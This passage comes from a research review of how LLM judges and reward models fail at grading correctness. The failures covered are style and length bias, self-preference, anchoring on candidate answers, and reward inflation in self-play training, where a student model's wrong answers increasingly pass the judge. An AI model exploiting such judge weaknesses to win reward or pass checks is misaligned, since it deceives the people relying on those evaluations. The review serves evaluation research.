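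Cao and colleagues asked judges to compare 50,013 answer pairs, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. When two judges picked different overall winners, they still agreed on 83.6% of the comparisons on single qualities, so much of their disagreement was about which qualities mattered most. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific.

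The judges agreed much less about correctness. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer had the more correct final result only 66.0% of the time, and on which was more factually accurate 64.2% of the time. Chance would give about 50%. If one answer is right and the other wrong, and two judges disagree about which is right, at least one of them has misjudged the pair. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because they cover only cases where the judges picked different winners, and judges that disagree about correctness are more likely to do that.

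Judges also discount errors to different degrees. Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality by predicting its overall verdicts from its verdicts on individual qualities. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma-4-31B gave more to following instructions. Even when two judges agreed on every quality that both had judged clearly, with at least 20 such qualities, they picked different winners 14.5% of the time.

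Most of these pairs are responses to open-ended requests, where empathy may deserve a lot of weight, so the estimates don't show that Gemma-3-27B would score an answer with a wrong sum higher because its tone was kind.

### What a false fact costs

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examines what drives overall verdicts on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions. The benchmark's judge compares a model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues changed the prompt so the judge also gave separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, then checked how closely the models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores.

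Averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. These correlations compare models, and a model that writes well usually also gets more facts right, so correctness could correlate strongly with the overall score even if the judge ignored it. The correlations therefore don't measure how much weight the judges gave each criterion. Each judge also gave all its verdicts in response to one prompt, so its verdict on style may reflect a general impression of the answer.

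A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the answers. Feuer and colleagues edited all the answers from their highest-scoring model, making one kind of change at a time, and measured how far the model's overall score fell. They added factual errors by hand, for example by changing a claim that something always holds to say that it never does. GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, made the other changes, with instructions to keep every factual claim.

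| Change to every answer | Drop in overall score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that had won 40% of its comparisons would win about 35% with a false fact in every answer, 15% with compressed answers and 2% with sarcastic ones. Compression lowered the win rate almost five times as much as a false fact did, and a compressed answer is very close to a terse correct one. Some of that loss may be fair, since a heavily compressed answer can be hard to follow and the prompt covered more than correctness. We also can't tell from the drop for false facts whether GPT-4o-mini, the judge, missed them or noticed them and gave them little weight.

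The same preference can mislead developers about whether training has improved a model. Feuer and colleagues examined three models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One model, Magpie, rose from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, while its score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The other two also scored higher on Arena-Hard-Auto and lower on world knowledge.

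These percentages all describe judges from 2023 or 2024. A current judge might penalise a false fact much more heavily.

### Crossing correctness with style

When a judge barely penalizes an error, even a small bonus for length can put a false answer above a correct one. For example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

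*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that varies correctness and style separately. It has 1,327 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both a right and a wrong answer, then produced each in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each right version with each wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt.

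The two answers have the same style in three of the nine pairs, the right answer is more elaborate in three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the other three. In the chat questions, concise right answers average 40 tokens and detailed wrong ones average 406. For four of the reward models, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the right answer higher.

| | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
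|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

When the styles match, the two answers differ mainly in content, so the middle column mostly measures whether a reward model detects the error. The Skywork model, which had the best average of nearly 40 models, got a quarter of these pairs wrong. The difference between the outer columns measures the effect of style. Skywork's 46.6% in the last column is close to chance, which means that a more elaborate style raised an answer's score about as much as being correct did. Style had a larger effect than correctness in mathematics and code, where Skywork's scores in that column were only 28.4% and 30.7%.

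Judges can also prefer plain answers. SOLAR did better when the right answer was the plainer one, so its 69.4% in the last column partly reflects this bias.

GPT-4o made RM-Bench's plainer versions by rewriting answers that had already been checked for correctness, so a rewrite may occasionally have removed or introduced an error. RM-Bench tested reward models, which output a score without writing reasoning, so its 2024 results don't apply directly to prompted judges.

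In September 2026, Cao and colleagues ran their 21 prompted judges on 286 pairs from RM-Bench. The table gives some of these judges' scores on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench, whose paired answers share a style.

| Pairs judged correctly (%) | JudgeBench, similar styles | RM-Bench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89.6 | 78.3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 81.2 | 83.6 |
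| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.7 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 60.4 | 67.8 |

Mistral-Small-24B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B do about equally well on JudgeBench, but the DeepSeek model scores 38 points higher on the RM-Bench pairs. Mistral-Small scores below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so something must have made it favor the wrong answers, and style is the obvious candidate. The DeepSeek model learned to write out long reasoning before it answers, which may explain why style affected it less.

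Newer judges do better on both tests. Gemma-3-27B scored slightly below chance on the RM-Bench pairs, while its successor of similar size, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, scored 78.3%. These numbers aren't comparable with the 2024 ones because the judges and the selection of pairs both differ. They may also overstate how well some judges detect errors, because the style differences in this sample largely reveal which answer is right. A judge whose style preferences happen to match the right answers could score well without finding any errors.

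### Answers seen alone

The twelve judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* gave many scores near the top of the scale, probably because most answers look good by themselves. Each prompt had a chosen and a rejected answer, and Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even the rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10.

Scores this close together produce a lot of ties. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the chosen answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two answers in 42.5%, and scored the rejected answer higher in 7.4%. A scale of 1 to 10 reduced ties to 27.1%, but the share of pairs in which the rejected answer scored higher rose to 11.7%. The chosen answers were the ones GPT-4 preferred, which aren't always the correct ones, so these figures measure how well the scores separate answers, not how often the judges missed errors.

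The scores also varied between runs. Each judge scored every answer ten times, with some randomness in its output. Even the most stable judges gave their most common score for an answer only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40 to 50%. When a right answer and a wrong one both usually get 8, a random one-point difference or a small bonus for detail can decide which ranks higher.

One remedy uses the probabilities behind the score. Just before a judge prints a rating, it assigns a probability $p_i$ to each possible score $i$, and the weighted average

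$$S = \sum_i i \, p_i$$

can separate answers that would get the same printed score. If a judge gives one answer an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, its average is 8.4. Another answer with an 8 at 0.7 and a 7 at 0.3 gets 7.7, although the most likely score for both is 8. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, weighted averages and a similar method based on the probability of answering "yes" raised average accuracy on pairwise tests by up to five points. They reveal a faint preference that the printed score hides, but that preference could still be for the longer answer.

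A judge's single scores often contradict its pairwise verdicts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using six answers to each of 650 questions. GPT-5-Chat's scores and pairwise verdicts agreed 77.7% of the time when the answers came from six models of very different strength, but 41.5% of the time when all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, where no other judge in the study did better. Ties probably account for part of this drop.

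### Familiar text and the judge's own answers

Judges tend to favour answers they wrote themselves. One likely reason is that a language model, which works by estimating how probable each next word is, assigns high probability to text in its own style. If a judge rates predictable text higher, it will favour its own answers and those of similarly trained models. But predictable wording is poor evidence that an answer is correct, because common misconceptions are also predictable.

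But a judge might also prefer its own answer because that answer is right. Nobody can separate the two explanations on essays or chat replies, which have no agreed correct answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used questions with checkable answers: 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, and short Python tasks. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model wrote each answer.

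Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of these judges, preferred its own answer in 55% of the mathematics comparisons. To find out how much of this it deserved, the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right and asked two things about them:

- When the judge chose its own answer, how often was that answer right? For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, it was right 96.6% of the time.
- When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, how often did the judge still choose its own? Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% of the time on MMLU.

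Both results can hold because the judge's own answer was rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs and the other model's is right in the remaining 40. If the judge chooses its own answer in all 960 of the first group and in 86% of the second, or about 34, then 960 of those 994 choices, or 96.6%, are correct. The bias barely affects the judge's overall accuracy, but it makes the judge reject the correct answer in 34 of the 40 pairs where the other model could have corrected it.

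Across the eleven judges, stronger models were wrong less often but kept their wrong answers more often. Chen and colleagues call this overconfidence. Selection could also explain it, since a strong model fails mainly on hard problems, where any judge would find the mistake harder to see.

The 86% also combines favouritism with missed errors. A judge that solved a problem wrongly will probably prefer the same wrong result from any author, because it judges that result correct. To isolate favouritism, researchers could show the judge answers with the same wrong result, some written by the judge and some by other models, each paired with the same right answer. Favouritism would be how much more often the judge picks its own wrong answers over the right one than it picks those of other models.

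Reasoning at length before the verdict made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, which suggests that they choose them at least partly because they miss the errors. A judge may also be drawn towards the conclusion of any answer it has just read, whoever wrote it, which is called anchoring.

### Labels that reward length

A judge can learn from its training labels to favor longer answers. Feng and colleagues give an example from JudgeLM-100K, a dataset in which each question has two answers scored from 1 to 10. The question in their example is whether eating too many eggs can give you "the runs". The answer "no" scored 2, while the longer one, which begins as a list of unrelated questions about barking dogs, sunburn and pillowcases, scored 4.

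Cao and colleagues describe the judgments used to train JudgeLM as generated, which suggests that a language model wrote them. Feng and colleagues are therefore probably wrong to blame human bias for such labels. If a language model did write them, the egg question shows how one judge's preference for length can pass to the next judge through its training data.

The example is also less clear-cut than it first appears, because the rambling answer, though terrible, isn't wrong. Towards its end, it repeats the question about eggs and answers "No, it is not true" with a short reason. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, a short answer scores 10 and a longer, more descriptive one scores 7. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often the dataset gives longer answers higher scores.

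Training on this data had mixed effects on judges. Feng and colleagues measured how often a judge's verdicts conflicted when they swapped the order of the answers. After training on JudgeLM-100K, the rate rose from 68.7% to 75.7% for the 3-billion-parameter version of the judge JudgeLRM, but fell from 81.5% to 64.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Biased labels could explain the increase, but the version that improved was trained on the same labels.

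Human labels are noisy too. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers to 50 questions, with different students seeing each pair in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the pairs from models of different strength and on 33.2% of the pairs from a single model. The students spent more than ten minutes on each of the harder comparisons, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause. These figures don't show that human labels favour length, however.

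Whether labels favor longer or shorter answers depends heavily on where the labels come from. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred answer tended to be more verbose in Nectar, a dataset with AI-generated preferences, and less verbose in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. A bias toward long answers would therefore raise a judge's agreement with the labels on Nectar and lower it on PPE Best-of-K.

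### What corrections achieve

Length correction is a statistical adjustment that developers make after the judge has given its verdicts. They fit a model that predicts those verdicts from which system wrote each answer and the difference in length, then use it to estimate how often each system would win if the answers were equally long. A version of Arena-Hard-Auto also adjusts for Markdown formatting. These adjustments can make a ranking of models fairer, but they don't identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

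The RM-Bench scores show roughly how much such a correction could gain. If it removed the influence of style completely, the Skywork model would score about 74.7%, its same-style result, on every kind of pair. Its score would rise from 46.6% on pairs where the wrong answer is more elaborate, but fall from 89.0% on pairs where the right answer is more elaborate. Its average would rise only from 70.1% to 74.7%, and it would still miss the errors it misses now when the styles match.

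A correction fitted to labelled examples can look far more successful than it is. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to Mistral-Small-24B's narrower verdicts on RM-Bench pairs, its accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 29.7% to 94.1%. The same procedure on JudgeBench raised accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.6%. The RM-Bench gain came from style differences that give away the right answer in that sample, not from Mistral-Small becoming good at finding errors.

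A prompt that makes correctness the only criterion, like the one Krumdick and colleagues wrote, deals more directly with errors that judges discount. The closest evidence on how much this helps comes from prompts that list several criteria. Cao and colleagues gave four judges prompts naming the six qualities that best predicted the labels in each dataset, and overall accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points. The criteria often included qualities other than correctness, and many of the labels were human preferences, so a prompt about correctness alone might do better on questions with right answers.

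Keeping the criteria fixed also makes a judge more consistent. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and use them for every pair of answers. With this method, 16.1% fewer verdicts conflicted when the order of the answers changed. A consistent judge can still be wrong, since no set of criteria helps if the judge doesn't notice the error.

Nemotron-340B-Reward gives each answer separate scores for correctness and verbosity, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores distinguished right from wrong answers only on the safety questions. There, wrong answers differ obviously from right ones, for example by giving dangerous information. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

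## Does solving the question first make a judge more accurate?

A judge can accept a wrong answer to a problem it can solve. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, for a total of $280. GPT-4 had to compare two wrong answers, $115 and $295. It worked out the subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 correctly, but wrote that they add up to $295 and declared that answer correct. When it got the question alone, it answered $280.

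This is an example of anchoring, since the answers GPT-4 had just read changed its own. The likely cause is that each word a language model writes depends on all the text before it, which here includes "$295". Telling the judge to solve the problem independently doesn't remove that answer from the prompt.

Zheng and colleagues tested two remedies with GPT-4 as the judge, using ten mathematics questions answered by the early open models LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, giving 20 verdicts per prompt. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

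| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Default | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the question step by step, then grade | 6 of 20 |
| Grade with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 wrote the reference answer itself, in an earlier call that contained only the question. Both remedies therefore have the judge solve the question first, but only one shows it the candidate answers while it does so. When GPT-4 could see those answers, it often repeated the mistake in the one it was grading.

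With 20 verdicts, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The larger drop from 14 to 6 may be partly because the default prompt listed six criteria, including depth and creativity, while the other two prompts named only correctness and helpfulness.

Later models show a similar gap between solving and judging. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested several models on pairs of answers to questions the models had solved correctly. The models still picked the wrong answer in 14.9 to 35.2% of the pairs. When the prompt included the correct answer, their overall judging accuracy rose to around 95%. Part of the gap may be due to luck, since a model that solves a question once won't necessarily solve it again.

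Reading the reasoning behind an answer seems to sway a judge whether or not the judge wrote the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had models judge answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. Showing the reasoning changed how often the judges passed an answer, and the pattern was much the same when a model judged its own answer as when it acted as an outside judge. So models' trust in their own wrong answers probably comes at least partly from reading the argument rather than from favouritism.

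### Four ways to solve first

Designers can separate the judge's solution from the candidate answer to different degrees.

| Procedure | What the judge sees while solving | What settles the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solving in the prompt | Question and candidate answer | The judge's opinion after it has written a solution |
| Committing first | Question and candidate answer | Whether the candidate matches the answer that the judge wrote down first |
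| Blind solving | Question only | Whether the candidate matches the judge's answer |
| Self-generated reference | Question only | The judge's opinion, with its own earlier answer in the prompt |

The four-paragraph solution to the divisibility question reaches 28 because it doesn't subtract the common multiples. A judge that solves in the prompt may make the same mistake and add 16 to 12. A judge that commits first has to write a line such as "My answer: 24" before it makes any comparison, and after that it can't accept 28. In blind solving, the judge never sees the 28. With a self-generated reference, the judge sees its own 24 next to the 28 and can still overrule either one. That helps if its own answer was wrong, but the polished explanation could also still persuade it.

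Committing first and blind solving both need answers that can be matched, such as a number or an option letter. Proofs can't be matched this way, because two valid proofs of the same theorem may not share a single line. A judge that only matches final answers will also accept solutions that reach the right result by faulty reasoning, such as a proof with a missing case.

Solving in the prompt is the most common of these procedures in off-the-shelf software, apart from supplying a reference. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Of the 24 prompts meant for tasks with a right answer, thirteen gave the judge a reference, nine told it to work out the problem with the candidate answer in view, and none made it commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's.

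Gozel goes too far in calling the version in those nine prompts ineffective. In Zheng and colleagues' test, failures fell from 14 to 6 when the judge was prompted this way, and GPT-4o scored about six points higher on JudgeBench with a similar prompt than with a plain one. But the method is unreliable with small judges. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, became less accurate on school mathematics when it reasoned before giving its verdict.

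### What matching costs

A judge that accepts only answers matching its own behaves like the simple model of factual judging. It rejects a right answer when its own answer is wrong, and it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. If it solves 60% of the questions, and its answer matches the candidate's 30% of the time when both are wrong, it rejects 40% of the right answers and accepts 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of the wrong ones.

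The invented judge from the first section accepted 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so 85% of the answers it accepted from its batch of 70 right and 30 wrong answers were right. The matching judge would accept 42 of the right answers and 3.6 of the wrong ones, so 92% of its accepted answers would be right. That is higher than the accuracy of either model alone (70% for the candidate and 60% for the judge), because an answer passes only when both models reach it separately. On the harder batch of 20 right and 80 wrong answers, 56% of the matching judge's accepted answers would be right, compared with 37% for the first judge.

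Whether this is worth rejecting 40% of the right answers depends on the use. Losing some right answers is acceptable when a system is choosing among sixteen, but not in a benchmark, where a model that is right 70% of the time would score about 46%. In training, a model would get no reward for right answers the judge couldn't find itself, which is a serious problem if the model is meant to become better than the judge.

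The calculation assumes that the judge is equally good at the questions the candidate got right and the ones it got wrong. Let $c_R$ be the share of the first group that the judge solves and $c_W$ the share of the second, and let $m$ be the share of its mistakes in the second group that match the candidate's. Then

$$\text{false rejection rate} = 1 - c_R, \qquad \text{false acceptance rate} = (1 - c_W)\,m$$

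Models trained on similar text tend to give the same wrong answers, which raises $m$. They also tend to fail on the same questions, which raises $c_R$ and lowers $c_W$. In every row of the table below, half the candidate answers are right and the judge solves 60% of all the questions.

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors ($c_R = c_W = 60\%$, $m = 30\%$) | 40% | 12% | 0.74 |
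| Same wrong answers ($m = 80\%$) | 40% | 32% | 0.64 |
| Same hard questions ($c_R = 80\%$, $c_W = 40\%$) | 20% | 18% | 0.81 |
| Both | 20% | 48% | 0.66 |

With both kinds of overlap, the judge accepts four times as many wrong answers as in the first row, although it solves just as many questions. *Competence, Not Accuracy* points out that a matching judge does no better than chance if it repeats the candidate's mistakes as often as it solves questions, even when it solves far more questions than a guesser would.

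The third row has the best balanced accuracy, but part of that comes from the judge accepting answers to easy questions and rejecting answers to hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. *Competence, Not Accuracy* measured this effect with Claude Sonnet as the judge of answers to factual questions. Counting ties as half, the judge scored a random right answer above a random wrong one 85.5% of the time, but only 73.5% of the time when both answers were to the same question.

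Published benchmark scores can also overstate how well a judge will solve questions. In the same study, Claude Sonnet scored 84.0% on the questions it finished in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 62.6% when unfinished answers counted as failures. The formulas should use the lower figure, because a judge that runs out of space has no answer of its own to compare with the one it is judging.

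Even when a judge isn't asked to solve the question, it may do so anyway and reject correct answers that differ from its own. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compared judges that had no source text to check against. A judge that saw only the answer flagged 20% of correct answers as wrong, while one that also saw the question flagged 54%. The question contains no evidence about whether the answer is right, but seeing it seems to have prompted the judge to form its own answer and mark down anything different.

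### Training against a judge that hasn't solved the problem

Zhou ran the largest test of solution-first judging, using self-play, in which one model acts as both student and judge. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school problems from GSM8K and judged them without a reference. It then trained on pairs of one answer it had accepted and one it had rejected. Zhou ran this cycle twice. A program compared the final answers with the dataset's, but its results were not available during judging or training.

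Zhou deliberately weakened the student by turning off its reasoning mode and requiring a short, fixed format. The student then solved about 21% of the problems, whereas Qwen3 models that could reason solved roughly 80% or more. This left the judge many wrong answers to catch.

On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards.

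The new wrong answers were shorter on average than the old ones, so the model hadn't simply learned to pad them. The judge's verdicts caused the inflation. When the model was trained on the program's results instead, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about three points.

Zhou then tried the remedies on an audit set of 128 test problems, about 90 of which had wrong candidate answers. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when prompted to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain. When it had to commit to its own answer first, with the candidate still in view, it accepted only one wrong answer (1.2%). Its committed answers were right 97% of the time, so it can't have rejected many right candidates. Llama-3.1-8B also improved when it committed first, accepting 3.5% of the wrong answers.

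Blind solving did equally well on all 1,319 problems. Qwen3-4B accepted 1.0 to 1.2% of the wrong answers and rejected 3% of the right ones. It solved 93% of the problems. If it also solved 93% of the problems the student got wrong, about one in six of its mistakes on them matched the student's.

Committing to an answer first probably explains only part of the improvement. In the ordinary grading setup, the judge had at most 256 tokens and could reply only with scores and an explanation in a fixed format, which makes an instruction to solve the problem hard to follow. The judge evidently had more room when it solved problems for the matching procedures, because Qwen3-4B could hardly have got 93% right otherwise. In Zhou's later runs with Gemma-3-12B as the student, the solving judge could reason and write up to 2,048 tokens. The drop from 71.9% to 1.2% therefore reflects both committing first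 and having space to work the problem out. Giving both judges the same space would show how much of the drop is due to anchoring.

The conditions also favoured matching because the judge solved 93% of the problems and the student solved 21%, although they were the same model. Most developers who need a judge want it to check answers to questions that are hard for the judge too.

Blind solving also worked when the judge's verdicts were used as the training reward. In three training runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. This kept wrong answers from inflating the reward, but the student's accuracy barely changed.

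With Gemma-3-12B as both student and judge, ordinary self-play inflated the pass rate by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and left it roughly unchanged in the other two. Zhou repeated three of the five runs with Qwen3-4B as a judge that solved each question before seeing the student's answer, and none showed inflation.

### Is Zhou's bound more than arithmetic?

Zhou presents a "falsifiable" limit on how far a judge can overstate a model's accuracy. If the judge passes a share $p$ of the answers and a share $a$ is really right, then

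$$p - a \le 1 - a$$

This only means that $p$ can't be more than 1, so no experiment could contradict it. A judge that accepts everything reaches the limit. Zhou uses the accuracy from before training in place of $a$. That version could be false, but only if training made the model less accurate.

How close the gap comes to its limit is a real finding, however.

| | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
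|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, altered school problems, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap reached more than 90% of its maximum in the first two rows and about half with reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judge understated the model's accuracy. Arithmetic alone can't predict any of these results, but it does explain why the danger is greatest when the model being trained is often wrong, since a model that is right 89% of the time has few wrong answers for the judge to accept.

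Zhou's limit for the matching procedures is similar. A judge that accepts only answers that exactly match its own can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets questions wrong, which here means at most 7%. This is also nearly true by definition, because the judge's answer can match a wrong answer only if it is wrong too.

The limit is more useful as a diagnostic. The judge that solved the problem in the prompt accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, which is above the limit, so its verdicts didn't come from the answers it would have given unaided. Zhou takes the excess as a measure of anchoring, but a judge that lacked the space to solve the problem properly would also exceed the limit.

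### When the judge's own solution is wrong

Zhou's best-of-N experiment on code gives a fairer comparison, because the judge had thousands of tokens whether or not it solved the problem first. The programs were written by Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows the gap between the share of selected programs that the judge approved and the share that passed the hidden tests.

| Judge | Ordinary grading | Committing first |
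|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 0.225 |

Sketching an algorithm before judging cut the 8B judge's gap by 40%. This was much less than the near-total improvement on school mathematics, where the answers are numbers and can be matched more exactly than programs. Sketching first made the 1.7B judge worse, since most of that model's own solutions were wrong. Requiring a complete program instead of a sketch gave nearly the same results, with a gap of 0.231 for the 8B judge and 0.664 for the 1.7B judge.

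Zhou also let Ministral-3-8B choose among its own answers to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The gap reached 0.348 when the model chose among sixteen answers. About a third of the answers had no readable final result, but among the complete, readable ones, a gap of 0.143 remained between single verdicts and the truth. The model therefore accepted too many wrong answers on harder mathematics as well. Zhou gives no result for committing first on these problems, so we don't know whether the remedy works there.

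Zhou tested only small judges. Gozel followed up by having Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 frontier model, grade solutions to short Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of twelve rounds, and each later round started from the two best programs so far. Half of a program's score came from tests available during the search and half from the judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

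In the solution-first version, Opus 4.8 solved each task once before grading began, and the judge compared every program with that solution. This is closer to blind solving than to "committing first", Gozel's term for it, because the judge solved the tasks without seeing any candidate programs. The table shows the results out of 96 programs for two runs of each version.

| Task | Ordinary grading | Solving first |
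|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the interval task, the function should merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which neither overlap nor touch. Opus 4.8 found the line that caused this, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score.

Opus 4.8 made versions of the same mistake without seeing any candidate, so what looks like anchoring may have another cause. It solved the interval task in only one of three attempts. The solution it used as a standard happened to be correct, but an incorrect one could have made the results as bad as before. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the task in all three attempts and, as an ordinary judge, was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs.

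Neither model could solve the duration task. Opus 4.8's solution accepted badly formed input, so it was the wrong standard to compare programs with. In one of the two runs, the programs ended up passing 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same as the judge's solution, while their reported score was 0.99.

The study is small, and two of its four tasks were so easy that the first programs were already correct. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The study's practical suggestion is to have a judge solve a few of the tasks several times before using it this way, and to check its solutions with tests it hasn't seen. For Opus 4.8, three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence.

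### The judge's own answer as a reference

With a self-generated reference, the judge can still disagree with its own solution, so a wrong solution doesn't necessarily determine the verdict. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared this procedure with having the judge solve the question within the grading prompt. The 11 judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large 2. They graded answers from three mostly weaker models on 21 tasks, with 100 questions per task.

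Models that answered more questions correctly were usually better judges overall, but this doesn't show that a judge uses its own solution when it grades. Most of the judges accepted too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Mistral Large 2 marked 22 percentage points more answers correct than actually were, and the least lenient judge marked 11 points too many. A lenient judge grades accurately when the candidate is right, which happens mostly on easy questions that the judge can also solve.

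For each question, Lin and colleagues recorded whether the judge could answer it and whether it judged the candidate answer correctly. They then used a partial correlation to measure how closely the two were related, controlling for whether the candidate answer was right. A value of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

When judges solved the question within the grading prompt, those that could answer it were only slightly more likely to grade an answer to it correctly. The correlation between the two was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset in the main analysis. When the prompt instead included the judge's own earlier answer as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and was above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 0.13–0.29 to 0.41–0.59.

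Most of the highest values, up to 0.93, come from an unusual writing task. The judge assessed another model's verdict on which of two texts was better, with its own verdict on the same texts as the reference. These values are weak evidence about detecting factual or mathematical errors.

A higher correlation between solving and judging also doesn't mean higher accuracy. Suppose a judge ignores the candidate's reasoning and only compares the final answer with its own. It will be correct whenever it solved the question, and it will reject every right answer when it didn't. The correlation will be strong whether the judge solves 90% of the questions or 20%. The increase mainly shows that the judges followed their references.

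On MMLU-Pro, giving a judge its own answer as a reference produced more accurate verdicts than having it solve the question in the judging prompt, but only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets. They also warn that a judge with a wrong reference may mark down a right answer for not matching it, though they didn't measure how often this happened. Such errors would explain why the weaker judges gained nothing, and they are what the trade-off for matching judges would lead us to expect.

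Training can strengthen the link between solving and judging without a separate call for the solution. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution and then choose between two answers, with half the reward for a good solution and half for the right choice. Its average accuracy on four judging tests rose from about 67% to 72.7%. The share of pairs it misjudged despite being able to solve the question fell by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when the reward depended only on the choice. The model still saw both answers before writing its solution, so the training may have taught it to resist anchoring on them but didn't remove the source of the anchoring.

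## How much does a reference answer help, and when does it mislead?

Solving the question first helps a judge least on questions it can't solve. A correct reference answer removes that limit because the judge then only has to compare two answers, which is usually much easier than working one out.

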